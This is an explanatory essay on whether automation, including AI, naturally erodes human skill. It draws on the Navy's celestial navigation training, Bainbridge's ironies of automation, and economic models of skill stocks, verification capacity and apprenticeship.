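# Is the Loss of Human Skill a Natural Side Effect of Automation?

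## What "hollowing out" means and why practice matters

Automation moves a task from a person to a machine, usually to save time or money. The person then stops practicing the task, and engineers and economists have long worried about what happens to that person's skill. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an irony of automation. The more a system can do, the more its operator's skill fades, and the less ready the operator is when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies this idea to present-day AI. People disagree about how much of the problem is inherent to automation and how much comes from the incentives and decisions around it.

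Celestial navigation in the US Navy is a first example. For more than a century, students at the Naval Academy learned to fix a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant. A skilled navigator could get within about 1.5 miles. By 1995 the Global Positioning System (GPS) could get within feet, and the Academy cut its full course in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). The Navy ended the training across the fleet in 2006. In WUNC's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers* (2016), Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed Navy training, explained that officers had to learn a complex electronic charting system and "we don't have infinite training time available."

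Then the Navy began to worry that an enemy could jam or hack the signal. The Academy resumed teaching star navigation in 2015, for three hours within a larger course, according to Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015). By July 2026 the Navy had lengthened its school for ship navigators from five weeks to seven, including sextant readings on the roof, according to *Steering the Fleet*, a US military news release from DVIDS. Merchant shipping has the same problem. Jamming hit 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, an expert told a parliamentary hearing, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). On October 1 the British coastguard agency told mariners to practice fixing their position by radar, by eye and by the stars, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation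 without GPS*.

"Hollowing out" joins three claims about cases like this one, and they need separate evidence.

Skill erosion is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, an officer who learned to use a sextant in 1990 might have lost the skill by 2005 after 15 years without practice. Beginners face a related problem called missed learning, in which they never acquire an ability because a machine does the work that used to teach it. In one example reported by WUNC, a Naval Academy instructor asked a class of about 20 who had ever found their position by the stars, and one hand went halfway up while another wavered.

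A verifier is someone who can tell whether a piece of work is right without relying on the machine that produced it. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the Navy's navigation course, wants graduates who can look at the electronic chart and say "that doesn't look right." A person can have the job of checking work without this ability. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026), a paper on software developers, uses the term "hollow orchestrator" for someone who still signs off on code after losing the ability to understand it. Counting the people who check work would not reveal this loss, because they are still in their jobs.

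Finally, in a self-reinforcing loop, a loss causes further loss of the same kind. Star navigators learn from other star navigators, so each one who leaves makes the next harder to train. Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded a nonprofit to keep the skill alive. It once had more than 500 navigators but disbanded in 2002 because, Carraway told the Los Angeles Times, the old ones had died. But the Navy's case also includes a correcting response, in which a loss sets off something that reduces it. The lack of any backup became alarming enough that the Navy paid to rebuild one.

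Hollowing out, in the full sense, is all of this happening together while rising measured output hides it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call the end state a "Hollow Economy." The parts can also occur separately. A ship's officer who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars may still catch a false GPS position by radar or by a lighthouse. In that case skill has eroded, but the ship still has someone who can check the GPS.

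Labor economists use the same phrase differently, to describe the decline of jobs in the middle of the pay scale. Siu and Jaimovich (2019) write that the middle of the American wage distribution has "hollowed out," a change economists also call job polarization, and a UK government paper on the labor market uses the phrase the same way. Either change could happen without the other, since a country could lose many of its middle-wage jobs while everyone still at work stayed as capable as ever, or keep every job while its workers lost skill.

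### Skill as a by-product

The Navy taught star navigation in a classroom, but people have learned many skills at work without separate training, as a by-product of making something that somebody else was paying for. Economists call this learning by doing.

Kenneth Arrow gave the idea its standard form in 1962. Growth theorists of the time treated technical progress as a trend over time. According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow thought such trend lines were a confession of ignorance and tied progress to experience instead. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour of work rose by close to 2 percent a year for 15 years without new investment, a total gain of about a third. Another was the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright's 1936 finding that the labor needed to build the Nth airframe fell in proportion to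 N^(−1/3), so that each doubling of the number built cut the labor per airframe by about a fifth.

Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, examined one such curve at the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber. The five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labor each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. This drop does not establish a ninefold gain in the workers' skill, because the engineers may have done much of the learning by making the aircraft easier to build. Wright's own list of causes included both the growing proficiency of the workman and the "ability to use less skilled labor" as tooling improved. So the same falling curve can accompany a workforce that is gaining skill or one that needs less of it. Thompson (2010), in *Learning by Doing*, a review of the evidence, found that where productivity keeps growing for long, something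 besides passive learning generally contributes.

Despite these doubts, the point about who bears the loss still holds. An employer who pays people to build aircraft also gets more practiced workers at no extra charge, but the accounts don't record that benefit. When a machine takes over the work, the employer therefore counts the wages saved but not the practice lost. The omission is worst for tacit knowledge, which people learn by working beside someone who has it and cannot fully write down, so there is no manual to rebuild it from. Part of the loss also falls on outsiders, such as the next employer or the customer who relied on somebody checking. A cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker is called an externality, and decision-makers tend to give it too little weight.

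Arrow also concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. If that is right, people lose little learning when a machine takes over the repetition and leaves them the unusual cases, but they lose a lot when it leaves them a screen to watch. Arrow's conclusion was about gaining skill, though, and people may still need repetition to keep a skill they already have.

### The job's skill, the person's and society's

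The word "skill" can refer to what a job demands, what a person can do, or the total available to a society. *What is Skill?* (Green, 2011) treats skill as a personal quality, uses "job skill" for the demands of the post, and notes that mismatches between the two can last. Navigation shows how the three can change separately. GPS reduced the skill the job demanded, but officers did not immediately lose their ability to navigate by the stars. The national supply of people with that ability then shrank over years through disuse, retirement and death, though the US Merchant Marine Academy never stopped training new ones. When the Naval Academy wanted to restore its course, an instructor at the Merchant Marine Academy supplied materials.

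Researchers often argue past one another about skill. Attewell (1990), in *What is skill?*, traced some of the stalemates in industrial sociology to rival schools defining the word differently. Pay is not a reliable measure of skill. Green points to British printers, who kept their skilled status and high wages long after technology that could replace their craft became available. A study showing that an occupation now requires more expertise doesn't show whether the people in it have kept theirs, and a decline in one group's ability doesn't establish that the whole society is short of skill. The economist Dani Rodrik, in *To work for us, AI must not think for us*, worries about society's "collective ability to think." Tests on individuals can provide evidence about that ability but can't settle whether it is declining.

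Newspapers also mix up how well people work with a machine and how well they do the same task without it (their unaided performance). Korea JoongAng Daily's *If AI hasn't taken your job, it may be sapping your skillset* cites an experiment on 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On a business problem outside the AI model's strengths, consultants who used the model were 19 percent less likely to reach the right answer. Using the tool badly hurt their performance, but the experiment compared people who had the tool with people who did not, so it cannot show that anyone lost a skill. The article puts it next to a study of doctors that did examine skill loss.

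### The arithmetic of a skill stock

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the basic bookkeeping: future capacity is whatever survives of present capacity, plus the practice and training that have newly taken effect. Write S for the stock of skill, d for the share that people forget each year, and P for the year's practice and training:

S next year = (1 − d) × S this year + P

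The stock stops changing when forgetting equals practice, or d × S = P. The stock is then P/d, which is called its steady state.

Suppose people forget 10 percent of their skill each year. Ten units of yearly practice then sustain a stock of 100, because people forget 10 and regain 10. If a machine takes over half the work, practice falls to 5. In the first year people forget 10 and regain 5, which leaves 95. In the second they forget 9.5 and regain 5, which leaves 90.5. The loss shrinks each year, and the stock levels off at 50, where people forget 5 units a year and regain 5.

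Halving practice halves the steady-state level of skill whatever the rate of forgetting, which only affects how long the decline takes. At 10 percent a year, the stock of skill is still near 80 after five years and takes between six and seven years to fall halfway to 50. The savings from the machine can start in the first month, so a manager who reviewed the change after two years would see the full benefit but a loss of less than a tenth of the skill.

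The ten percent in the example is a round number. *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022) uses the partly random way Greece assigns teachers to posts to estimate that their skill depreciates by 4.3 percent a year. An extra year out of formal employment lowered the test scores of a teacher's students by 0.05 standard deviations. At 4.3 percent a year, skill would take about 16 years to fall by half. But those teachers were out of work altogether, which is not the same as working beside a machine, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for teaching, flying and reading scans.

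The longer training takes, the more capacity an organization needs at the start. Gan and Gan work out a case in which 10 percent of capacity disappears each period and new training takes four periods to add any. Capacity shrinks three times before the first trainees contribute, so an organization whose capacity must never fall below 1 has to start with 1.372.

Most of the disagreement is about P, which need not come from ordinary production. Simulators and drills count if they work, and the Navy now orders its ships to practice star navigation on ocean crossings. It is also unclear how much practice a person gets from work done with a machine's help. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) assumes that assistance replaces human effort one for one, and proves that under this assumption more assistance lowers the steady-state distribution of skill. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills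 and AI Adoption* (2026) allows for either outcome. In its model, people who work alone drift toward a skill level of 1, and people who work with AI drift toward a level η. The AI users end up less skilled than the others if η is below 1 and more skilled if it is above 1. The value of η has to be measured for each task.

The plain equation doesn't produce a runaway loop either, because the stock, S, always settles at a steady level. A runaway loop occurs only if a fall in S makes P fall too, as when too few experts remain to teach.

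### Three senses of "natural"

Calling the loss of skill a natural side effect of automation may mean that it will happen whatever anyone does. It may mean that the loss is the default when each party cuts its own costs and nobody acts to prevent it. Or it may mean only that the loss is common and depends on choices about training and job design.

A single workplace that automated a task and kept the skill by drilling its staff is enough to refute the claim that automation necessarily erodes skill. It would not refute the claim that skill erodes by default, since somebody had to decide on the drills and pay for them. Testing that claim requires workplaces where nobody tried to preserve the skill. Showing that employers' choices determine the result requires comparing employers who bought the same machine and arranged the work differently.

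The Naval Academy and the Merchant Marine Academy both had GPS, but only the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, so GPS did not make that loss inevitable. It is harder to say whether the loss was the default, meaning what happens without intervention, because the Naval Academy dropped its course deliberately, after a review and consultation with ship commanders. For the economy as a whole, Catalini and colleagues do see a default. They argue that it will head toward the Hollow Economy if "left unmanaged," but that this outcome is "not inevitable."

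There are four competing views of what happens to skill. The first is that cost saving itself erodes it, because a more reliable machine reduces both the need for human skill and the chances to practice it, as in the model of *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026). The second is that a market for training is missing: a skilled worker can leave for a rival, so an employer who pays to build the skill cannot count on the return, and too few employers pay. The third is that the outcome depends on how managers divide the work. Its best-known precursor is Harry Braverman's thesis that capitalism deskills labor, which Attewell (1987) disputed on theoretical and empirical grounds in *The Deskilling Controversy*. The fourth is that automation shifts skill upward by removing simple tasks. According to a 2025 result by the economists Autor and Thompson, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026),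 this depends on which tasks the machine takes. The expertise an occupation demands rises when the machine takes its least expert tasks and falls when it takes the most expert ones.

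## The view that cost saving itself wears skill away

On the first of these views, even an employer who counts every cost, including the cost of future mistakes, will let skill decline once a good machine has made it less valuable. If this is right, wiser managers and a better market for training would not be enough to prevent the loss.

### The work left to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the engineering case using process plants, where operators keep quantities such as temperature and pressure on target. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible, leaving them only the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

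Watching an automated plant does not maintain the skill needed to take control of it. When experienced operators change a setting, they make few adjustments and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overcorrect, and the output swings above and below the target. Bainbridge warned that operators who have only been watching may perform like beginners again. They may cause these swings and then be unable to tell whether the original fault or their own corrections are responsible. They also take over only when something has gone wrong, when the job demands more skill than usual.

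Knowledge fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often. People who run a plant by hand may also come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. Even a fully practiced operator has no time for this when taking over in an emergency.

Watching an automated plant is also hard. Experiments on vigilance found that people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm breaks. Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

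Early success can hide the loss of skill because the first people to oversee an automated system often learned by doing the work themselves. The operators of 1983 had learned by running plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills," which later operators would lack. The same may be true of software today. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites company figures showing that AI generates about three-quarters of new code at Google and engineers approve it. Many of those engineers learned by writing code themselves, so their ability to catch errors now is little evidence of how well people who start today will catch them in the future.

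### An equation for experience

Catalini and colleagues put the same worry into an equation:

dS/dt = δ · Te^γ · (Tm + σ·Tsim)^(1−γ) − d·S

It has the same structure as the simple equation for a stock of skill, but it breaks practice and training into parts:

- S is the experience that lets a person judge work that no metric fully captures, and dS/dt is how fast it grows or shrinks.
- Te is time spent in formal education.
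- Tm is time spent on measurable work, meaning tasks whose results can be turned into data. These are also the tasks that a machine can learn to do.
- Tsim is time spent practicing for its own sake, as in a simulator or a mock trial. The fidelity σ, between 0 and 1, is the value of an hour of this practice compared with an hour of real work.
- γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of theory compared with practice. It is high for theoretical physics and low for starting a business.
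- δ sets how much experience a given mix of study and practice produces, and d is the rate at which people lose it.

This equation multiplies study by practice, so neither can fully replace the other. If practice falls to zero, no amount of study produces any experience.

Steady-state skill is S = (δ/d) · Te^γ · (Tm + σ·Tsim)^(1−γ). If γ is 0.5 and education stays the same, skill is proportional to the square root of practice. Suppose a machine takes over most of a job and a worker's practice falls from 100 hours to 10. The square root of 10/100 is about 0.32, so skill eventually falls by about 68 percent.

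Suppose the worker spends the 90 freed hours in a simulator with a fidelity of one half. Those hours count as 45, which brings total practice to 55. The square root of 55/100 is about 0.74, so the loss shrinks to about 26 percent. Avoiding any loss at that fidelity would take 180 hours of simulation, twice the time the machine freed.

These results depend heavily on γ, which Catalini and colleagues do not estimate. Without simulation, the same reduction in practice lowers skill by about 84 percent if γ is 0.2 but by only 37 percent if it is 0.8. They argue plausibly that γ is well below 1 for many high-stakes jobs, but that still allows a wide range of skill losses.

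The equation also leaves out time spent steering and checking machines, which Catalini and colleagues count as one of four uses of human time. Under the equation, a person who spends all day checking a machine's work therefore learns nothing from it. Yet checking may well teach something. If an hour of checking taught half as much as an hour of doing the work, spending the 90 freed hours on checking would also reduce the loss to 26 percent.

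In the paper's account, a loss of experience leads to a loss of verifiers by raising the cost of checking work. That cost is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the work is sound, divided by the checker's experience. The time can be milliseconds for programming errors that a compiler catches, or years for a bad venture capital investment. At a fixed wage, a 68 percent fall in experience makes every check about three times as expensive. When a check costs more than an employer will pay, the work goes out unchecked.

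But wages may not stay fixed. In a later part of the paper, experts' pay rises faster than their experience, so a more experienced verifier costs more per task, and a loss of experience would make verification cheaper. Whether lost skill makes verifiers too expensive to employ therefore depends on how pay responds, which is an assumption of the model.

### Experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues also describe a "Codifier's Curse" that affects people who already have the skill. When a lawyer corrects a contract drafted by an AI system, or an engineer fixes its code, the correction can become training data for the next system. In the model, recorded knowledge grows partly through deliberate research and partly through the time experts spend steering and checking machines. That time is multiplied by a capture rate β, the efficiency with which digital systems record what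 the experts do. Experts earn their pay largely from unusual cases, and each one they solve on the record adds to the examples used to train the next system.

Experts as a group would gain by withholding their corrections, but each does better by accepting the pay, because somebody else usually has the same knowledge and would sell it. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off.

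Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, is a partial real-world case. Its answers helped train the first AI coding models, and programmers then began asking the models instead. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that new questions fell from more than 200,000 a month in 2014 to 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before these models existed, as search engines and documentation improved. It shows that programmers now add much less to a public source of expertise, but question counts don't measure whether programmers became less skilled.

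Catrinescu also models a company whose senior staff train its AI tools through their corrections. Nobody has measured how fast this happens. In the model, the company's stock of senior staff halves in 2037 if it captures their judgment, and in 2051 if it captures none.

The Codifier's Curse reduces what a job demands of experts, but it does not itself erode their skill, since they don't forget what they know when a computer records it. Their skill erodes only if they then stop practicing and do nothing to replace that practice.

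### Why a careful organization keeps less skill

Gan and Gan state this view most precisely. They consider an organization that reviews work for errors, such as changes to an important software service. Its reviewers have evidence from basic tests that anyone could run, their own expertise and an automated checker. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time.

The argument starts from diminishing returns. The three sources of evidence add together, and each additional unit usually catches fewer errors than the one before. In the model, raising the staff's expertise from 1 unit to 2 catches about 9 more errors in every 100 with the weakest of three checkers, but only about 0.2 more with the strongest, because that checker already catches nearly all of them.

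During an outage, that extra unit of expertise leads to about 14 more errors being caught in every 100, whichever checker has failed. But outages take up only a fifth of the time. Averaged over working periods and outages, the gain is about 10 errors in every 100 with the weakest checker and about 3 with the strongest.

Expertise also costs money to maintain. Staff lose 15 percent of their expertise each period, training costs money, and practice means doing by hand some work that the machine could do faster. The organization therefore adds expertise only until the next unit would cost more than the errors it prevents. A better checker reduces the number of errors that expertise prevents but not the cost of maintaining it, so the organization cuts back, and its expertise gradually falls to a lower level.

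Gan and Gan calculate the result for three organizations that have each gone a long time without an outage and differ only in how good their checkers are.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught, checker working | Errors caught when the checker first fails | Errors caught after 10 periods of outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
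| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

An outage is most dangerous at the start, when the staff who work with the strongest checker catch only slightly more than the 12.6 percent of errors that people with no special training would catch. They recover because the organization starts rebuilding their expertise at once, and after ten periods they are within about 6 points of the staff with the weakest checker.

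The organizations in this calculation bear all the harm from the errors they miss, and they foresee the loss of skill, so neither poor incentives nor complacency explains their loss. Poor incentives do make the loss worse. With the middle checker, an organization that bears only 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears all of it.

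*Managing the Human Fallback* models an employer who has no fear of losing workers to rivals and values their skill only for the times when the AI fails. Workers become less necessary if the AI fails less often, but not if it only gives better answers when it works. Even greater reliability does not always reduce the employer's investment in skill. People in this model learn best beside a system that mostly works but sometimes fails, so the employer may involve them most when reliability is intermediate. The two models therefore disagree about which improvements in a machine threaten skill, and the answer depends on whether people still contribute something while the machine is working.

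### When the result reverses

Gan and Gan's result holds only if human expertise and the checker are substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less useful. But some tools produce evidence that only an expert can interpret, and improving such a tool makes the expert more valuable.

Strict limits on false alarms can also reverse the result. If reviewers may wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of good work, they need strong evidence to flag anything, and with weak evidence they catch almost no errors. A better checker can give them nearly enough evidence to justify a flag, so that their own expertise can supply the rest. This makes their expertise worth more.

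In the model, this exception can occur only if the permitted false-alarm rate is below about 2.3 percent and people and the checker together catch fewer than half of the errors. Once the checker and the basic tests catch half of the errors without expert help, improving the checker again leads the organization to keep less expertise. The exception therefore protects skill when machines are weak, but not when they are highly capable, which is the case that causes the most concern.

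Replacement training is a more promising exception. Expertise need not fall if simulations or exercises teach as much as the lost work did, at a cost the organization will accept. In the illustration, a small amount of training costs less than practice on real work, so the organization with the strongest checker keeps some training after it has dropped all routine practice. Skill may also last longer without practice than the model assumes. And the calculation no longer applies if the people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, because their evidence then does not simply add together.

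### Whether the conclusion follows

All of these figures come from models. Gan and Gan describe their parameters as illustrative, not estimated. They cite evidence of weaker unaided performance in colonoscopy and aviation, but say this evidence does not separate their mechanism from other possible causes.

One proposed experiment could test whether cost saving itself wears skill away. An organization would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, then repeatedly test each team without it. A second random assignment would give some teams extra training, to find out whether this prevents the decline. The experiment would have to be large, because a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean cases measures the expertise of the organization with the middle checker only to within about 0.8 units, and that organization would lose just 0.37 units in a period without practice or training.

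Catalini and colleagues assume a key step in their argument. In their formal model, human work on measurable tasks shrinks as machines learn to do more of them, while time spent on simulated practice stays fixed, so experience declines. They conclude that experience falls "unless directly offset" by more simulated practice. This supports their claim, which is only that experience declines by default.

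They also argue that AI could supply the missing practice. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the research, suggests that beginners could use AI as a "sandbox" and potentially compress years of work experience into months. This is only a forecast. Replacement practice does not require new technology. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that was impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behavior of a plant, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions.

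Nuclear regulators already require something similar. Under US rules that Gan and Gan describe, reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role each quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Operators also practice responses to specified abnormal events every year.

Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for such faults has to teach general problem-solving strategies. Catalini and colleagues add that if people can simulate a task perfectly, a machine can learn to do it. On their account, simulation can bring people up to the edge of existing knowledge but not beyond it.

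This second limit is less damaging than it first appears. People can still learn a task that a machine can do, as naval officers do by practicing with a sextant. If a task is too poorly understood to simulate or automate, people still have to do it themselves, and they get practice from the real work. The most serious gap is in rare and unfamiliar failures. Routine work gave people little practice with those either, but it did teach them how a system normally behaves, and they could improvise from that knowledge.

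Replacement practice can therefore maintain skill, but cost saving makes that practice hardest to fund where the machine works best. Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may require the greatest investment in training. In Gan and Gan's model, the organization with the most successful checker chooses to invest the least.

A company may see little sign of lost skill in its accounts. In Catrinescu's baseline model, the company loses no output until 2032, and the loss is only 1.5 percent by 2035. By then its capacity to do work that the AI tool doesn't cover has fallen by about 41 percent. These dates come from the model's assumptions.

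### Whether a cheaper loss is a harm

In Gan and Gan's model, the organization that lets its skill decline is better off by its own measure. From the same starting level of expertise, its total cost per period, including harm from missed errors, is 1.835 with the weakest checker and 0.701 with the strongest. Over a long run that includes outages, it misses 15.0 percent of errors with the weakest checker and 8.8 percent with the strongest. Anyone who cares only about how many errors are missed should prefer the organization with less skilled staff and the better machine.

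However, the errors fall at different times. During outages, the organization with the strongest checker misses 41.3 percent of errors, compared with 23.0 percent for the one with the weakest. A low average is not very reassuring if a single error during an outage could be disastrous. Errors may also be more common during outages, because the same change to a system can both disable the checker and introduce new faults. In that case, an organization that plans for the same error rate during outages as at other times will keep too little expertise.

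One response is to set a minimum standard, such as requiring that the organization always be able to catch at least half of the errors without its checker. With the strongest checker, this requirement raises the cost per period by 0.106, or about 15 percent, to 0.807. That is still less than half the cost with the weakest checker. In this example, the organization could use the strongest checker, keep a reserve of skill and still save most of the money. It might not keep the reserve, though, because going without it costs less.

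An organization also has protections other than human skill. During an outage, it could flag more work as suspicious. If it tolerated false alarms on 20 percent of good work instead of 5 percent, staff with the strongest checker would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start of the outage instead of 21.5 percent. It could also delay decisions or suspend the service. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where this was simple and cheap, but noted that an aircraft in flight cannot be shut down. Losing skill is therefore much more dangerous in some jobs than in others, even if people forget at the same rate.

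An organization's total cost also leaves out what its workers lose. Catrinescu estimates for one example team that the workers had paid 93 percent of the cost of building the capability that an AI tool replaces. The employer can save money overall while those workers lose much of the value of what they paid for. Bainbridge thought that skill also mattered to operators because it gave them status and reason to be confident that they could take over if they had to. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual.

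## The view that a missing market for training is to blame

Gan and Gan's organization lets skill decline because the skill has become worth less than it costs to maintain. On the second view, the skill is still worth more than it costs, but nobody produces it because the people who would gain from the training have no way to pay the people who could provide it. If so, better ways of paying for training would restore at least some of the skill that automation removes.

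### Who pays for general training

General training teaches skills that are useful to many employers. *Managing the Human Fallback* summarizes the economist Gary Becker's 1962 analysis of who would pay for it. In his account, a trained worker can quit and earn their full new value elsewhere. The first employer has to match that wage, so it gets no return on the training and refuses to pay for it. The worker pays instead, by accepting lower wages while learning, and later collects the whole return.

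Employers' fear of losing trained workers to rivals can therefore explain a shortage of training only if something also prevents workers from paying for it themselves.

Some employers do pay for general training. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke explained in 1999 that they do so because wages often rise more slowly with skill than output does. If training raises a worker's output by 20 a year but raises the wage that rivals offer by only 12, the employer keeps 8 for every year the worker stays, which may cover the cost of the training. A labor market in which workers struggle to earn their full value elsewhere can therefore produce more training than a perfectly competitive one.

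Beginners have also done routine work in return for their training. Interns at investment banks copyedit spreadsheets, medical residents draw blood and new kitchen staff chop vegetables, according to Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics notes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review. Trainees were already producing something valuable, so firms tolerated the risk that rivals would hire them.

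AI is taking over much of this work. "The currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing," Rayo says in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

### A gap of 20 that stops training worth 100

Suppose an employer spends 30 on teaching a beginner and 10 on wages, and the beginner does routine work worth 45. A machine then cuts the value of that work to 10.

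| | Before the machine | After, at the same pay | After, with no pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the beginner's work | 45 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of teaching | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Wages | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Employer's gain or loss | +5 | −30 | −20 |

Before the machine, the employer made a small profit on each beginner. Afterward it loses 20 even if the beginner works for nothing.

Now suppose the training would raise the beginner's later earnings by 100. The beginner would gladly pay the employer 20 to be taken on, and both would be better off. But most beginners have no savings, and a bank that lends to them cannot repossess their skill if they fail to repay. So the training doesn't happen, even though it would produce far more than it costs.

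If the machine also reduces the value of expertise, so that training would add only 15 to later earnings, then teaching the beginner costs more than it is worth. The training still disappears, but not because a market is missing. Anyone who blames the missing market therefore has to show that the skill remains valuable once the machine is in use.

### How beginners end up with worse teachers

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) extends the problem from one employer to a whole economy. In its model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Experts combine their own skill with routine tasks, which they assign to machines or novices. Each novice works for one expert and enters the next period with the same skill as that expert.

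In the basic model, people can learn only by working beside an expert, because the skill they are learning is tacit knowledge, such as a banker's sense of when a number looks wrong.

Novices compete to work for the best experts by accepting lower pay, since a better mentor means higher earnings later. But pay cannot fall below zero, and novices cannot borrow to pay an expert. Ide interprets zero pay loosely, to include modest pay for extremely long hours. When pay reaches this floor, more novices want to work for the best experts than those experts can take. Ide's example is McKinsey, which accepts 0.6 percent of applicants, though firms like this also turn people away to select the most able.

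This limit on pay leads the best experts to automate too much. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine gains the extra output immediately. The novice loses the chance to become a highly skilled expert and pass that skill on, but cannot offer the expert a share of the future income it would bring.

In Ide's illustration, there are as many novices as experts, and each expert who takes on novices needs 1.7 of them, so the best 59 percent of experts employ all the novices. Automation then reduces the need to 1.2 novices per expert. Every novice still has a job, but employing them all now takes the best 83 percent of experts. Some novices therefore learn from less skilled experts who previously employed none, and these novices later become weaker mentors themselves.

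Growth in the model depends on how quickly the skill of the best experts spreads. In each period, output is multiplied by

(novices per expert)^θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. At Ide's value of 0.5, automation cuts growth from about 30 percent per period to just under 10 percent, with no fall in the number of entry-level jobs.

Output still rises at first, because the machines are twice as productive as novices and more experts are now producing. It starts 68 percent higher than it would have been without the new automation, but the advantage shrinks to 41 percent after one period and 19 percent after two. After three periods output is about the same as without the automation, and after four it is 16 percent lower. Judging by Ide's discount rate, a period lasts about ten years, so total output would not show a loss for some 30 years.

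Whether people are worse off overall depends on how much weight future income gets, which economists often disagree about. Ide's illustration gives each year's income about 4 percent less weight than the year before. Ide's formulas then imply that automation lowers the weighted total by about 17.5 percent, leaving out the cost of the machines. If the weight falls by 5 percent a year instead, automation raises the total by about 7 percent.

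Direct evidence for this mechanism is scarce. Economists have measured declines in junior hiring in some occupations exposed to AI, but Ide acknowledges that those studies do not track where the juniors go next. The closest evidence comes from other disruptions. A 2006 study by Oyer, which Ide cites, found that economists who graduated into a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions, with lasting effects on their research output. This supports the idea that a first workplace matters, but it does not show that automation sends people to worse ones.

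### When the best experts take more beginners

Ide's result reverses if automation lets the best experts take on more novices in total. Suppose a senior lawyer has 40 hours a week for supervision and spends them all on one large case with six juniors. An AI tool then takes over a third of the juniors' work, so each case needs only four. If supervising a case now takes 20 hours a week, the lawyer can run two cases and train eight juniors instead of six.

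This requires the tool to make the remaining juniors quicker to supervise, so that supervision time per case falls by a larger proportion than the number of juniors. If each junior takes as long to supervise as before, four of them need about 27 hours, and the lawyer must also spend some time checking the tool. The lawyer then cannot run more than one and a half cases, which would employ at most six juniors. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than this kind of expansion.

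Automation can also be harmless if it removes tasks that teach nothing. If a novice spends half the day reformatting documents alone, automating that work may not reduce their contact with an expert. An expert with fewer novices may also teach each one better. Ide adds both possibilities in extensions to the model. How much they matter depends on which tasks novices learn from, which differs from job to job.

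### When an apprenticeship still pays

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) studies a single expert and apprentice. The apprentice has no money and can leave at any time, so the expert teaches gradually and benefits from the apprentice's work along the way. AI takes over the simplest work, so the apprentice has to know more before becoming useful. But it can also raise the output of a fully trained person, which gives the expert more to teach and the apprentice more reason to stay.

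The result depends on a ratio that Garicano and Rayo call expertise leverage, which is what a trained person produces using AI divided by what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above the constant e (about 2.718), the apprenticeship is certain to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the argument shows where this number comes from. Let V be the yearly output of a trained person, r the interest rate and T the length of an unpaid apprenticeship in years. An apprentice who learns too much too early will do better by leaving. To prevent this, the expert has to spread the teaching out, so that the apprentice's output starts at V·e^(−rT) and grows at rate r until it reaches V. Discounted back to the start, each year's output is worth the same amount, so the whole apprenticeship is worth

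T · V · e^(−rT)

to the expert. This is largest when T equals 1/r, and the apprentice then starts at V/e, or about 37 percent of a trained person's output. If AI alone produces less than that, it does not disrupt the plan. If AI produces more, the apprentice has to start at a higher level, which leaves the expert less to teach and less to gain.

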